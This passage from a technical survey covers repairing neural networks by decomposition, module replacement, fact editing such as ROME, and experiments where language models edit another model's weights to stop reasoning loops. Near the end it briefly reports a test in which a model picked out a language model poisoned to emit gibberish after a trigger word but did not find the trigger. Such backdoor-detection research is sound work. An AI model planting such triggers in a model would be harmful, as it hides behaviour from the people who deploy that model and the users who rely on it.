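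- For any two components that use the sets of neurons Sᵢ and Sⱼ, the overlap |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ| is at most γ.
- Every component leaves out at least a fraction η of the original neurons.

The first condition focuses on the decision boundary because a slight disturbance can change the answer there, whereas almost any reasonable copy will agree with the original on easy inputs. Nobody can compute the boundary of a large network exactly, so Lee and colleagues used the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the original network's two highest scores.

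To find the components, the team copied the network for each class, froze the copy's weights and trained a mask that switched off half the neurons. The training data included artificial inputs placed very close to the boundary. The reassembled network outputs the class whose component gives the highest score. The team set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.5 and η to 0.3. They tested a small language transformer on two text datasets, and two image networks on CIFAR-10.

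| Network and data | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, encyclopedia entries in 14 classes | 5.2% | 0.363 | Passed |
| BERT-small, news stories in 4 classes | 21.3% | 0.395 | Failed |
| ResNet-34 (convolutional), images | Above 10% | Within limit | Failed |
| DeiT-small (transformer), images | Above 10% | Within limit | Failed |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can largely be decomposed but that vision models are hard to decompose, because they spread the information about each class over shared features. The evidence for this is limited, since decomposition succeeded in only one of two language tests and the vision results come from a single set of images. Lee and colleagues caution that the two language tasks differ in several ways, so the cause of the failure on news stories is unclear. A failure also shows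 only that this search found no suitable components, and a better search might find some.

A comparison with Wanda, a pruning method, shows why agreement with the original network is a poor test on its own. On the encyclopedia entries, Wanda's fourteen components disagreed with the original on only 1.0% of the boundary inputs, but their overlap with one another was 0.994, meaning they were nearly identical networks.

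Even the components that passed share many neurons. The most similar pair in the successful test had an overlap score of 0.363, which means that just over half of each component's neurons were also in the other. Two randomly chosen halves of a network would score about 0.33, because on average they share a quarter of its neurons and together cover three quarters (0.25/0.75). With fourteen components that each keep half the neurons, the average neuron belongs to seven of them, so changing one neuron in the original network would affect seven classes on average. Storing the components as separate copies would keep the change local but take about seven times as many neurons.

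### Groups of neurons that are active together

Dividing a network by class assumes that people already know which jobs to look for. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let a program find the jobs and the neurons at the same time. They ran a varied set of texts through three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each text, relative to its usual level. The program assigns every neuron and every text to one of K modules so as to maximise

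(average activation within modules) × (harmonic mean of module sizes)

where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. The second factor prevents lopsided divisions. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two equal modules have a size of 50 × 50 = 2,500 each and a harmonic mean of 2,500. If one module takes 99 of each and the other takes 1, the harmonic mean drops to about 2. The program moves each neuron to the module where it raises the score most, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

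The method scored 20.8 for ten modules in the 3-billion-weight model, compared with 12.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods. The gap is partly due to the standard methods not being designed to maximise this score. Yu and colleagues also report that their modules match meaningful topics better and are more useful in later tasks.

The method prevents modules from overlapping by assigning each neuron to exactly one. It also fixes the number of modules beforehand, so it would divide even random activations into ten modules. Earlier searches that began with functions chosen by people found sets of neurons that overlapped considerably. Yu and colleagues say that the assignment reflects a neuron's primary function and that the neuron may take part in others. Their score rises when neurons in the same module are active on the same texts, but it doesn't measure what passes between modules,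 so it is stronger evidence about what the modules represent than about how isolated they are.

A dense layer may already work like a mixture of experts, using a few small parts for each input. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, tested this on the middle feed-forward layer of three small language models, the largest with 410 million weights. Boix-Adsera trained smaller dense layers, and mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 tiny experts that used only a few at a time, to reproduce the layer's outputs on activations from real text. With the same number of active neurons, the mixtures were usually more accurate.

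The mixture's advantage came from the data. When Boix-Adsera replaced the activations with random ones that had the same averages and correlations, the mixture was no longer significantly better in the largest model. The data matters even for a layer that only has to copy its input, a list of d numbers. If every input has a single 1 and 0 everywhere else, a mixture can give each position its own one-neuron expert and use one expert at a time, while a dense layer needs d neurons. If the inputs are instead equally likely to point in any direction, a mixture that uses fewer than d/2 neurons at a time can't copy them accurately unless it has exponentially many combinations of experts to choose from.

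These results are good evidence that a layer's computation on real text is sparse, but they don't locate any experts inside the original layer. The experts are parts of the substitute, which has more neurons in total than the layer it imitates and may produce the same outputs in a different way. To repair an expert, an engineer would first have to replace the original layer with the substitute and accept the substitute's errors.

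### Single neurons with one job

Researchers look for groups of neurons partly because they believe single neurons are unreadable. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Nick Cammarata, who helped spread that view, now disputes it. In an October 2026 essay, he argued that the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

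Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. He calls the underlying process recursive generalisation, in which a neuron responds to one thing early in training and later also responds to related things. His example from a language model is a neuron that responds first to "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. The audit counts "poles", the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation, which can have different meanings. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older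 model. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning.

Sampling error for 500 neurons is around 4 percentage points, so it can't explain most of that increase. The increase may well come from a change in what counts as an explanation. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls the work solid but warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as results of the same test. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and that a technical paper on the language-model experiments is still to come.

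According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. The definition matters because a broad enough label covers almost anything. "Pointed shapes" is a reasonable label because it correctly excludes the dobermann and the snail, but each of the other labels needs the same check.

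Nanda also worries that an explanation of a neuron may be correct but incomplete. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could help carry out a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This objection would hold even if all of Cammarata's percentages were right, because they describe what activates each neuron, while a repair depends on how later layers use the neuron's output, alone and in combination with others. A readable neuron may feed hundreds of computations that its label doesn't cover.

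### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights, on the assumption that the natural parts of a network may not coincide with its neurons or layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, much of it also work from Goodfire, write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term before the remainder, Δ, is a subcomponent. It reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes its result along another, u. If v = (1, −1) and u = (2, 0), the subcomponent subtracts the second activation from the first and adds twice the difference to the first output. For activations of (5, 5) it contributes nothing, so the network doesn't need it for that input.

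A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways. The method, called VPD, looks for one in which each input needs few subcomponents. An additional network predicts an importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at every position in the text. The training program then multiplies each subcomponent by a number chosen between g and 1 and checks whether the output stays the same. At g = 1 the subcomponent has to stay whole, and at g = 0 the program may shrink it or remove it altogether. The loss has five terms:

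- the change in the output when the program chooses the multipliers at random;
- the change when an adversary chooses them to do as much damage as possible;
- the total importance of all subcomponents, to keep the number in use low;
- a further penalty on subcomponents that matter for many inputs, which encourages the method to split those that do two jobs;
- the size of the remainder Δ.

The adversary is meant to expose parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing only one shifts the score by 5, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together would find neither important. The adversarial test is the right one for local repair, which changes one part while its neighbours stay in place.

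Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they made available, 9,972 remained in use. Each position in a text needed an average of 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%. The number in use hardly changed when they made between half and four times as many subcomponents available, which suggests that it depends more on the network than on the method's settings.

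Many of the subcomponents were readable. Two of them helped the model predict the bracket ">" after an earlier "<". In one example, the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one of the two subcomponents lowered this to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046, after which the model favoured other closing marks. Subcomponents in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, and a single pair accounted for much of the attention to recent words across heads. The parts that designers build into a transformer, such as attention heads, therefore do not necessarily match the way its computation is divided.

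The subcomponents are less independent than the small number in use suggests. Keeping only those with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training. The adversary did far more damage, with the divergence from the original output reaching 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers and 40.2 after 320. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be too much to ask, since an adversary can exploit random interference, and that an engineer needs robustness only to realistic changes, but they don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

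They also edited a single subcomponent. Six subcomponents in the third layer responded specifically to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The team kept the reading direction of one of these and replaced its writing direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but it also changed predictions elsewhere.

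For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues used LoRA to train a small correction to the same weight matrix. One part of the training loss rewarded the "o" and another penalised changes to the surrounding text. They chose the training examples using the emoticon subcomponent, so the trained correction also relied partly on the decomposition. With only 10 examples, it had smaller side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but larger ones in other text. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller in both. Knowing what the subcomponent did was still enough to make a working edit by hand without any training examples. The researchers call their experiment preliminary and say they picked a task that suited the method, since the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

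## Repair experiments on networks divided into modules

The emoticon edit changed one small part of a network that still ran as a whole. Some software engineers have tried an approach closer to ordinary maintenance, in which they divide a network into modules, then replace or retrain the module that performs badly.

### One module for each class

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) started with 16 small image classifiers, each with one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons. Each classifier sorted images into ten classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, ten letters or ten kinds of clothing. They split each classifier into ten modules, each of which detects one class, such as the digit 5.

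To make the module for 5, a program copies the network and runs training images of 5s through it. The program deletes the weights of any neuron whose total is zero or less, since ReLU would turn that total into zero anyway. It stops before the copy becomes too sparse to work. The copy now classifies every image as a 5, because the program has removed the weights that recognised other digits, so the program runs some images of other digits and restores weights that the network needs for those. Finally, it merges the other nine outputs into a single "not 5" by averaging their weights.

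The number of restored weights determines how separate the modules are and how well they work. Pan and Rajan measured the overlap between modules from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). One version of their method kept the overlap below 0.15 in 14 of the 16 networks, but the recombined modules averaged only 22.93% accuracy (random guessing would give 10%). The version they adopted had overlaps of 0.40 to 0.75 and almost matched the original networks' accuracy.

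The recombined network runs all ten modules on the same image. If exactly one module outputs "yes", its class is the result. Otherwise, the result is the class whose module gives "yes" the highest probability. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points on average, but that average includes a gain of 3.45 points in one network and a loss of 2.14 in another.

Like the experts in a mixture, these class modules run in parallel, and each gives a final answer. They have no named intermediate output, so an engineer can see which class is wrong but not which step failed. They also contain copies of many of the same weights, so a fault in an early layer may be present in all ten modules.

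Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, designed their modules to share weights. Each module is a mask that selects weights from one trained network, and training pulls every mask towards the average of all the masks. This sharing keeps the recombined network small but makes it harder to repair one class without affecting others.

Convolutional networks need a different method because they apply the same weights at every position in an image, so deleting a weight would affect every position. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, instead record which positions in a layer's output stay inactive for a class and leave those positions out of that class's module. Dividing three ResNets this way reduced accuracy by 1.77 points on average. Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues,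 in *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, extended the approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. One of their aims was to add a language to a translation network without retraining it from scratch.

### Replacing a faulty module

In their 2020 paper, Pan and Rajan created a fault by training a digit classifier on 6,000 images of each digit except 5, for which they used only 500. They then replaced its module for 5 with the one from a four-layer network trained on the full data. This raised accuracy from 96.82% to 98.66% with no further training.

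The repair worked well, but conditions were favourable because the fault was in one class and a sound network for the same ten digits already existed. Replacing one module gave a better classifier than switching to that network, which had scored only 96.79%. However, Pan and Rajan did not try training the faulty classifier a little longer on the missing 5s, which most engineers would do first.

Replacement was less successful when nobody had planted a fault. Pan and Rajan took four classifiers with one hidden layer and replaced each of their modules, one at a time, with its counterpart from a classifier with four hidden layers. The deeper classifiers were 1.9 to 7.6 points more accurate, but replacement improved accuracy in only 10 of the 40 cases by their count, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points on average. This is probably because the recombined network compares the modules' probabilities,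 and modules from different networks may differ in confidence even when they are equally likely to be right. Waibel had a similar problem when he compared activations from two separately trained consonant networks.

Replacement worked better in the convolutional networks, where modules from the same dataset raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Pan and Rajan also estimate that reusing or replacing modules emits about 37 times less carbon dioxide than training from scratch. That comparison favors modules, because the usual way to correct one class is fine-tuning, which uses far less energy than training from scratch.

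Pan and Rajan motivate module replacement with the case of Google Photos, which once labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing the label. Pan and Rajan suggest taking a replacement module from a network without the fault, or from a small network trained on just the two confused classes. They acknowledge that replacement depends on a suitable network, which may not exist, and that simply removing the "gorilla" module would not fix the misclassification.

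### Retraining a group of layers

An engineer who has no replacement module can retrain the faulty one. *DeepArc* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2023) divides a network by depth into modules, each a run of consecutive layers that extract similar features. In the paper's illustrative example, a ResNet with 54 blocks of layers, the three main modules are blocks 4 to 8, 25 to 36 and 38 to 50.

Ren and colleagues created faults by replacing weights with random values until accuracy on the training data had dropped by 10%, 30% or 50%. They also tested adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. On average, they needed to retrain less than 20% of the neurons to reach about the same accuracy as ordinary retraining, and training was 32.85% faster. Training time fell by a smaller share than the number of retrained neurons because every image still has to pass through the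 whole network, and the error signal has to travel back from the output to the retrained layers.

Random damage is a convenient fault to repair because the network worked well before it, whereas a network that has learned a mistake from its data has no earlier, correct state to return to. *NeuSemSlice* (2024) criticises modules made of whole layers as too coarse, and instead groups important neurons from different layers by what they respond to.

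Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ArchRepair*, search for the block of layers most responsible for a network's mistakes. They give every neuron a suspiciousness score:

s = (share of misclassified images that activate it) / (that share + share of correctly classified images that activate it)

A neuron that is active for 80% of the misclassified images and 40% of the others scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67. The program then lowers the score if the loss is about as sensitive to this neuron as to the average one. It chooses the block with the most neurons scoring above a threshold.

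ArchRepair redesigns the chosen block as well as retraining it, letting each layer receive the output of every earlier layer in the block and choosing among six operations for each connection. The repair data are the original training images plus 1,000 test images that the network got wrong. On CIFAR-10, ArchRepair raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 85.00% to 88.29%. Six other repair methods, three of which fine-tune the whole network, reached between 85.13% and 87.20%. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset, every method lowered the accuracy of DenseNet-121, and ArchRepair took it from 48.73% to 46.84%.

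It is unclear which test images these accuracies cover. Qi and colleagues say they removed the 1,000 failed images from the test set, but ResNet-18's 85.00% before repair must come from the full set of 10,000. The network got 8,500 of those right, so removing 1,000 errors would have raised its accuracy to 8,500/9,000 ≈ 94.4%. If the 88.29% after repair also comes from the full set, the repaired network was tested partly on images from its repair data.

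An earlier experiment in the paper retrained weights without redesigning any part of the network or adding the failed images. Retraining one block of ResNet-18 took about half as long as retraining the whole network, and it raised accuracy by 0.19 points rather than 0.73. Most of ArchRepair's larger gain must therefore come from the redesign, the additional images or the uncertain test set.

The repair also affected behaviour it did not target. When Qi and colleagues repaired ResNet-18 for one kind of image corruption, such as fog, accuracy usually rose for other kinds as well. These side effects were helpful, but a repair can also make unrelated behaviour worse.

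### Correcting a doubtful concept with more experts

*Tuning-Free Accountable Intervention for LLM Deployment* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents CLEAR, a method for language models that classify text, such as restaurant reviews by star rating. CLEAR combines a mixture of experts with a concept bottleneck, whose concepts include whether the reviewer liked the food. For each concept, a separate gate selects a few experts in each expert layer. This gives each concept its own subnetwork, but the subnetworks draw from the same experts and can overlap.

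CLEAR identifies likely mistakes by measuring the entropy, or uncertainty, of the gate and of the concept prediction. A gate that gives four experts a share of 0.25 each has an entropy of 1.39, while a gate that gives one expert 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17. When both entropies are unusually high, the program runs more experts for that concept. Training prepares the model for this by gradually increasing the number of active experts in the later part of training.

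With the language model T5, this raised the score for concepts in restaurant reviews from 89.63 to 91.25. The rating score rose from 81.30 to 82.14 in one table and to 81.80 in another. Running the extra experts on every review lowered the rating score by 2.49 points, so it matters that CLEAR picks out the doubtful ones. For film reviews, the rating score rose by 0.32 points, but the test set of 50 reviews is too small for such a gain to mean much.

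Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary T5 on mistakes that people had identified. Its rating score rose from 82.65 to 83.34, starting and finishing higher than CLEAR's. But on a separate set of reviews its score fell from 82.64 to 80.67, a side effect that CLEAR avoided. CLEAR leaves the weights unchanged, so it can correct an answer but does not repair the network, like a birdwatcher's override in a concept bottleneck. It also relies on the model's uncertainty to detect mistakes, so it misses any that the model makes with confidence.

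### Fixing one component of a captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) provide the main evidence that improving one component does not necessarily improve the whole system, in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. They studied a system that writes captions for photographs using three separately trained components. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image. A language model turns these words into 500 possible captions without access to the image. A reranker then chooses the caption that best fits the image.

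People can read what these components pass to each other, so the team could test a repair before building it. For 1,000 images, they paid online workers to correct one component's output, fed the corrections into the rest of the system and asked workers to judge the new captions.

| Simulated fix | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
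| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The captions did not improve when people corrected the listed activities. The fall of 0.7 points amounts to only seven images and may be due to chance. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the word, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

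The designers also couldn't tell from the readable outputs where to start. They had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but the reranker mattered more. In some cases, several components contributed to the same error. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had given "blender" a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence.

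These results partly support local repair. Fixing any one component improved the captions overall, and fixing all three improved them by 29.1 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains (27.5). But the workers' corrections simulated nearly perfect components without changing any weights, so a real repair would probably achieve less.

### Errors that cancel

Nushi and colleagues warn that the problem can be worse when engineers have tuned a component to suppress the errors of an earlier one. This co-adaptation can make a correct repair introduce a new error. Suppose a heating system's sensor module reads 2 degrees high, and its control module has learned to subtract 2. In a room at 20 degrees, the sensor outputs 22 and the controller correctly works with 20. If an engineer fixes the sensor, it outputs 20, but the controller still subtracts 2, and the system behaves as if the room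 were at 18.

Training on the final temperature alone allows this to happen. If b is the sensor's error and c is the controller's adjustment, the loss is

loss = (b + c)²

The loss is zero both when b = 0 and c = 0 and when b = 2 and c = −2, so training does not favor the first solution. From the second solution, correcting only the sensor raises the loss from 0 to (0 − 2)² = 4. Correcting only the controller also raises it to (2 + 0)² = 4 and leaves the system 2 degrees high. An engineer who tests one change at a time would reject both repairs, even though making them together would correct both modules.

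Training each module against fixed labels at the interface can prevent this. The sensor learns to match thermometer readings, and the controller learns from true temperatures, as in the independent training of concept bottlenecks. Someone has to provide those labels, though. The system is also less accurate until somebody repairs the sensor, because the controller no longer compensates for the sensor's 2-degree error.

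Engineers can instead retrain the controller after correcting the sensor. This requires more data and computation, and new tests of everything the controller affects. In a chain of ten modules, a change to the first could require retraining the other nine, which is close to full retraining. Retraining the later modules may also fail to help, since Wu and colleagues found that improving the first model can make the second perform worse, even after the second is retrained.

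A third option is to test combinations of repairs. This would show that the sensor and the controller need correcting together, but n possible repairs have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 7 for three repairs and 1,023 for ten. Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 on simulating and judging the full set of fixes for their 1,000 images. After a test finds a good combination, engineers still have to build the repairs.

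### Comparison with the same number of weights elsewhere

None of these experiments compared retraining a module with fine-tuning the same number of weights elsewhere in the network, so a successful repair may show only that changing some of a network's weights can improve it. Ren and colleagues compared DeepArc with retraining the whole network, and Pan and Rajan report no alternative repair for their faulty module.

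Qi and colleagues came closest by applying ArchRepair to each of four blocks in turn. Their search had selected block 4 in ResNet-18 and block 3 in ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Before repair | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.00 | 85.37 | 86.38 | 85.09 | 88.29 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.17 | 82.12 | 84.31 | 89.58 | 87.25 |

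The search picked the best block both times, and repairing the wrong block of ResNet-50 gave results up to 3 points worse. But in ResNet-18, each block is several times as large as the one before, so block 4 may have done best because it had the most weights to adjust. Size can't explain the result for ResNet-50, where block 3 did better than the larger block 4. This is reasonable evidence that the choice of block matters, subject to the doubts about the test set.

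Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, also found that it matters which layers are retrained. They retrained different portions of image networks and concluded that retraining only the later layers does not make a network robust to adversarial images, because the weakness lies in the early layers that extract simple features. Every deep network has early and late layers, so this result is not specific to networks divided into modules.

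The weights-only experiment by Qi and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that repairing larger units works better. Retraining the weights of a single neuron in ResNet-18 brought accuracy to 85.18%, and retraining those of a whole block brought it to 85.19%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

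## Repair experiments on undivided networks

If retraining one neuron works as well as retraining a block of layers, engineers may not need modules, only a way to find and change the few weights that cause a fault. Researchers have tried this mostly on language models, and for years they mainly worked on correcting wrong or outdated facts.

### Finding a fact and editing it

The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It starts with a search called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The first run saves all the model's hidden states as it answers normally. The second adds noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", which usually ruins the answer. The third adds the same noise but restores one saved hidden state. If "Paris"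 becomes likely again, that hidden state carried the fact. In GPT-2 XL, the middle feed-forward layers had the largest effect at the last token of the subject's name.

ROME then edits one feed-forward matrix, W, as if it were a memory that returns a value for each key. The key, k, is the list of activations that reaches the matrix when the model reads "Eiffel Tower". The program looks for a value, v, that would make the model answer "Rome", and changes W so that k now produces v. In its simplest form, the edit changes the matrix's output for any activations x by

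change = (v − Wk) × (k·x)/(k·k)

If the edited subject's key k is (1, 1) and the edit must raise the first number of the output by 2, that number rises by 2 for x = (1, 1), by 1 for x = (1, 0), and not at all for x = (1, −1). The edit therefore affects other subjects less the more their keys differ from the edited one. The full formula also uses statistics from ordinary text to protect the most common keys. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the new fact was more likely than the old one in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, the correct answer was the more likely one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edits.

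Editing a fact in one layer of a language model is local repair in a network with no modules. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that using causal tracing to search for the right layer contributed little to the repair. They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J and found that the success of each edit was almost unrelated to the tracing result for the same fact and layer. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little, and the layer's number predicted success far better than the tracing result did. Across several variants of the editing task, tracing helped predict success in only one, and only slightly.

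Both results can be right. Since all layers add to the same hidden state, a layer that had no part in recalling "Paris" can still add a strong enough signal for "Rome" to outweigh it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fault was in the edited layer.

The success rates depend on the test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, point out that earlier tests fed edited models the correct answer token by token and only checked each next token. When the models had to write their answers unaided, as they would for a user, the success rate was 38.5% instead of the 96.8% reported before. The methods also failed when the team made 1,000 successive edits to the same model, as maintaining its facts would require.

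### A language model that edits weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a research post from November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT had a language model do the whole repair. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the weights of other networks and a plain description of the task. Astra could write new weight values but could not train the networks.

One of those networks controlled a car in a physics game. Before the repair, the car drove into a ramp and stalled, and it failed in all 256 attempts. Astra received the network's 171,664 weights as text and, in a single reply, changed about 3.5% of them. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

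The repair that drew most attention was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For this repair, Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model 50 times on batches of practice problems. It changed 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total), and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit helped the model finish its answers rather than teaching it any mathematics. Before the edit, 93% of answers reached the 32,768-token limit, mostly because the model kept repeating itself, and afterwards 33% did.

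Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out from the published weights what the edit does. It changes 64 columns in each of two feed-forward matrices, in layers 15 and 19 of 24, according to

W′ = W − 6·u·uᵀ·W

The vector u is a direction in the hidden state, with length 1, and u·uᵀ·W is the part of the matrix's output that lies along u. Subtracting this part once would remove it, but the edit subtracts it six times. That multiplies it by 1 − 6 = −5, so a contribution of 0.1 along u becomes −0.5. The 64 neurons output about 50% more along u when the model is looping than when it finishes, so the edit has the strongest effect during loops. It counteracts the fault, but it is not clear that it removes the cause.

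### Four places to stop the same loop

Other researchers soon stopped the loops by changing other parts of the same model. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Claude raised the looping model's accuracy from 6.7% to 58.1% with the same 50 runs, and to 51.4% with only ten. Its edits acted at the output, rescaling the final hidden state and adjusting the scores of "Wait" and the marker that ends the reasoning.

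Rescaling the final hidden state changes how random the model's choices are. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model picks them with probabilities of 88% and 12%. Halving both scores changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. Users can get the same effect without changing the weights by raising a sampling setting called temperature. Kundu tested the rescaling alone and reached 20.9% to 22.1% in mathematics, so a little under a third of the gain there came from a change of temperature. Nearly all of the gain on a test of following instructions also came from this change.

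Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, used Astra again and ran 16 searches on two sizes of Qwen3.5. Three searches used the same model and the same mathematics goal. All three changed the same matrix in the last layer but improved accuracy by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The best one changed 1,023 values and the worst about a million. In six of the 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights because gains on practice problems didn't hold up. The smaller model's mathematics edit also raised its score on SciBench, a set of university science problems, by 20.10 points, more than the 17.11 points from an edit made for SciBench. That would make sense if both edits mainly stopped the same loops.

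Syed used ordinary training. He had the model answer practice problems with its reasoning mode off, kept the correct answers, and used them to find the weights with the largest gradients. He then trained only those weights, which took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Most of these weights were in the first three layers, far from Astra's edit. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved in each experiment.

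| Experiment | Where the edit acts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Layers 15 and 19 | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, best search | Layer 23, the last | 8.35 | 37.80 |
| Kundu, Claude Opus 5.5 | Output | 6.7 | 58.1 |
| Syed, training of 1,398 weights | Mostly layers 0 to 2 | 15.4 | 42.9 |

The experiments used different sampling settings and token limits, so the rows are not a ranking. They extend Hase and colleagues' finding from facts to behaviour. An engineer who saw only one of these results might conclude that the loops come from the layers in that row, but the other three rows would contradict that conclusion.

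Syed's edit seems to work by adding a nearly constant shift to the model's hidden states, rather than by targeting a looping mechanism. Of its 1,398 weights, 888 receive activations that hardly vary from one token to the next. One of those activations stays near 2.2, so raising a weight it feeds by 0.1 adds about 0.22 to the output at every position in every text. To check whether a constant shift was enough, Syed trained an edit confined to such weights, then replaced it with three fixed lists of numbers added to the original model's hidden states. The original model solved 11.5% of 96 problems, the edited model 42.7%, and the original model with the three lists 45.8%.

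He also ran the control that the experiments with modules lacked, changing the same number of weights somewhere else. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%, so the choice of weights matters a great deal at that size. Training 139,750 random weights gave 43.4%, about as good as the same number of well-chosen ones. Astra's edit was almost that large. For this fault, training that many weights works almost anywhere in the network, so the figure of 0.016% doesn't show that the edit was precisely targeted.

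### How much the repair is worth

The unedited model solves 41.0% of the same problems when its reasoning mode is off. Most of the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% therefore comes from removing an obstacle that users could have avoided by turning that mode off. Syed's own edits mostly just match the 41.0% baseline.

The gain also depends on how the model is run. The original test allowed 32,768 tokens and penalised tokens that had already appeared, which itself discourages repetition. Without the penalty and with a quarter of the tokens, Syed found that Astra's edit raised accuracy only from 15.6% to 24.0%. Under the original settings, counting only answers that finished, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the 1,398-weight edit scored 45.7%. When answers had to finish within 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and the 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5%. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating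 and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite a separate analysis by Curtis Pyke that also found that the gain shrank sharply under other sampling settings.

Astra's edit may still do more than end loops. Syed added a larger version of his own edit to it at half strength, and the combination solved 62.2% of the test problems, ten percentage points more than Astra's edit alone. He suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and his makes the model stop once it has finished. He chose the half strength using the same test problems, so the 62.2% is probably slightly too high.

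It is unclear whether Astra understood what it was repairing. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an editor who can test many changes may find one by search that raises a score, without understanding the network. Tests of Astra's understanding have so far had mixed results. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, confirmed that Astra can tell from a small network's weights alone which game the network plays. On three new games, it worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. When shown two small language models, one poisoned during training to produce gibberish after a trigger word, it picked the poisoned one in all ten runs. But it never found the trigger or described the behaviour, and an engineer would need both to trace a fault.

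### An audit with planted faults

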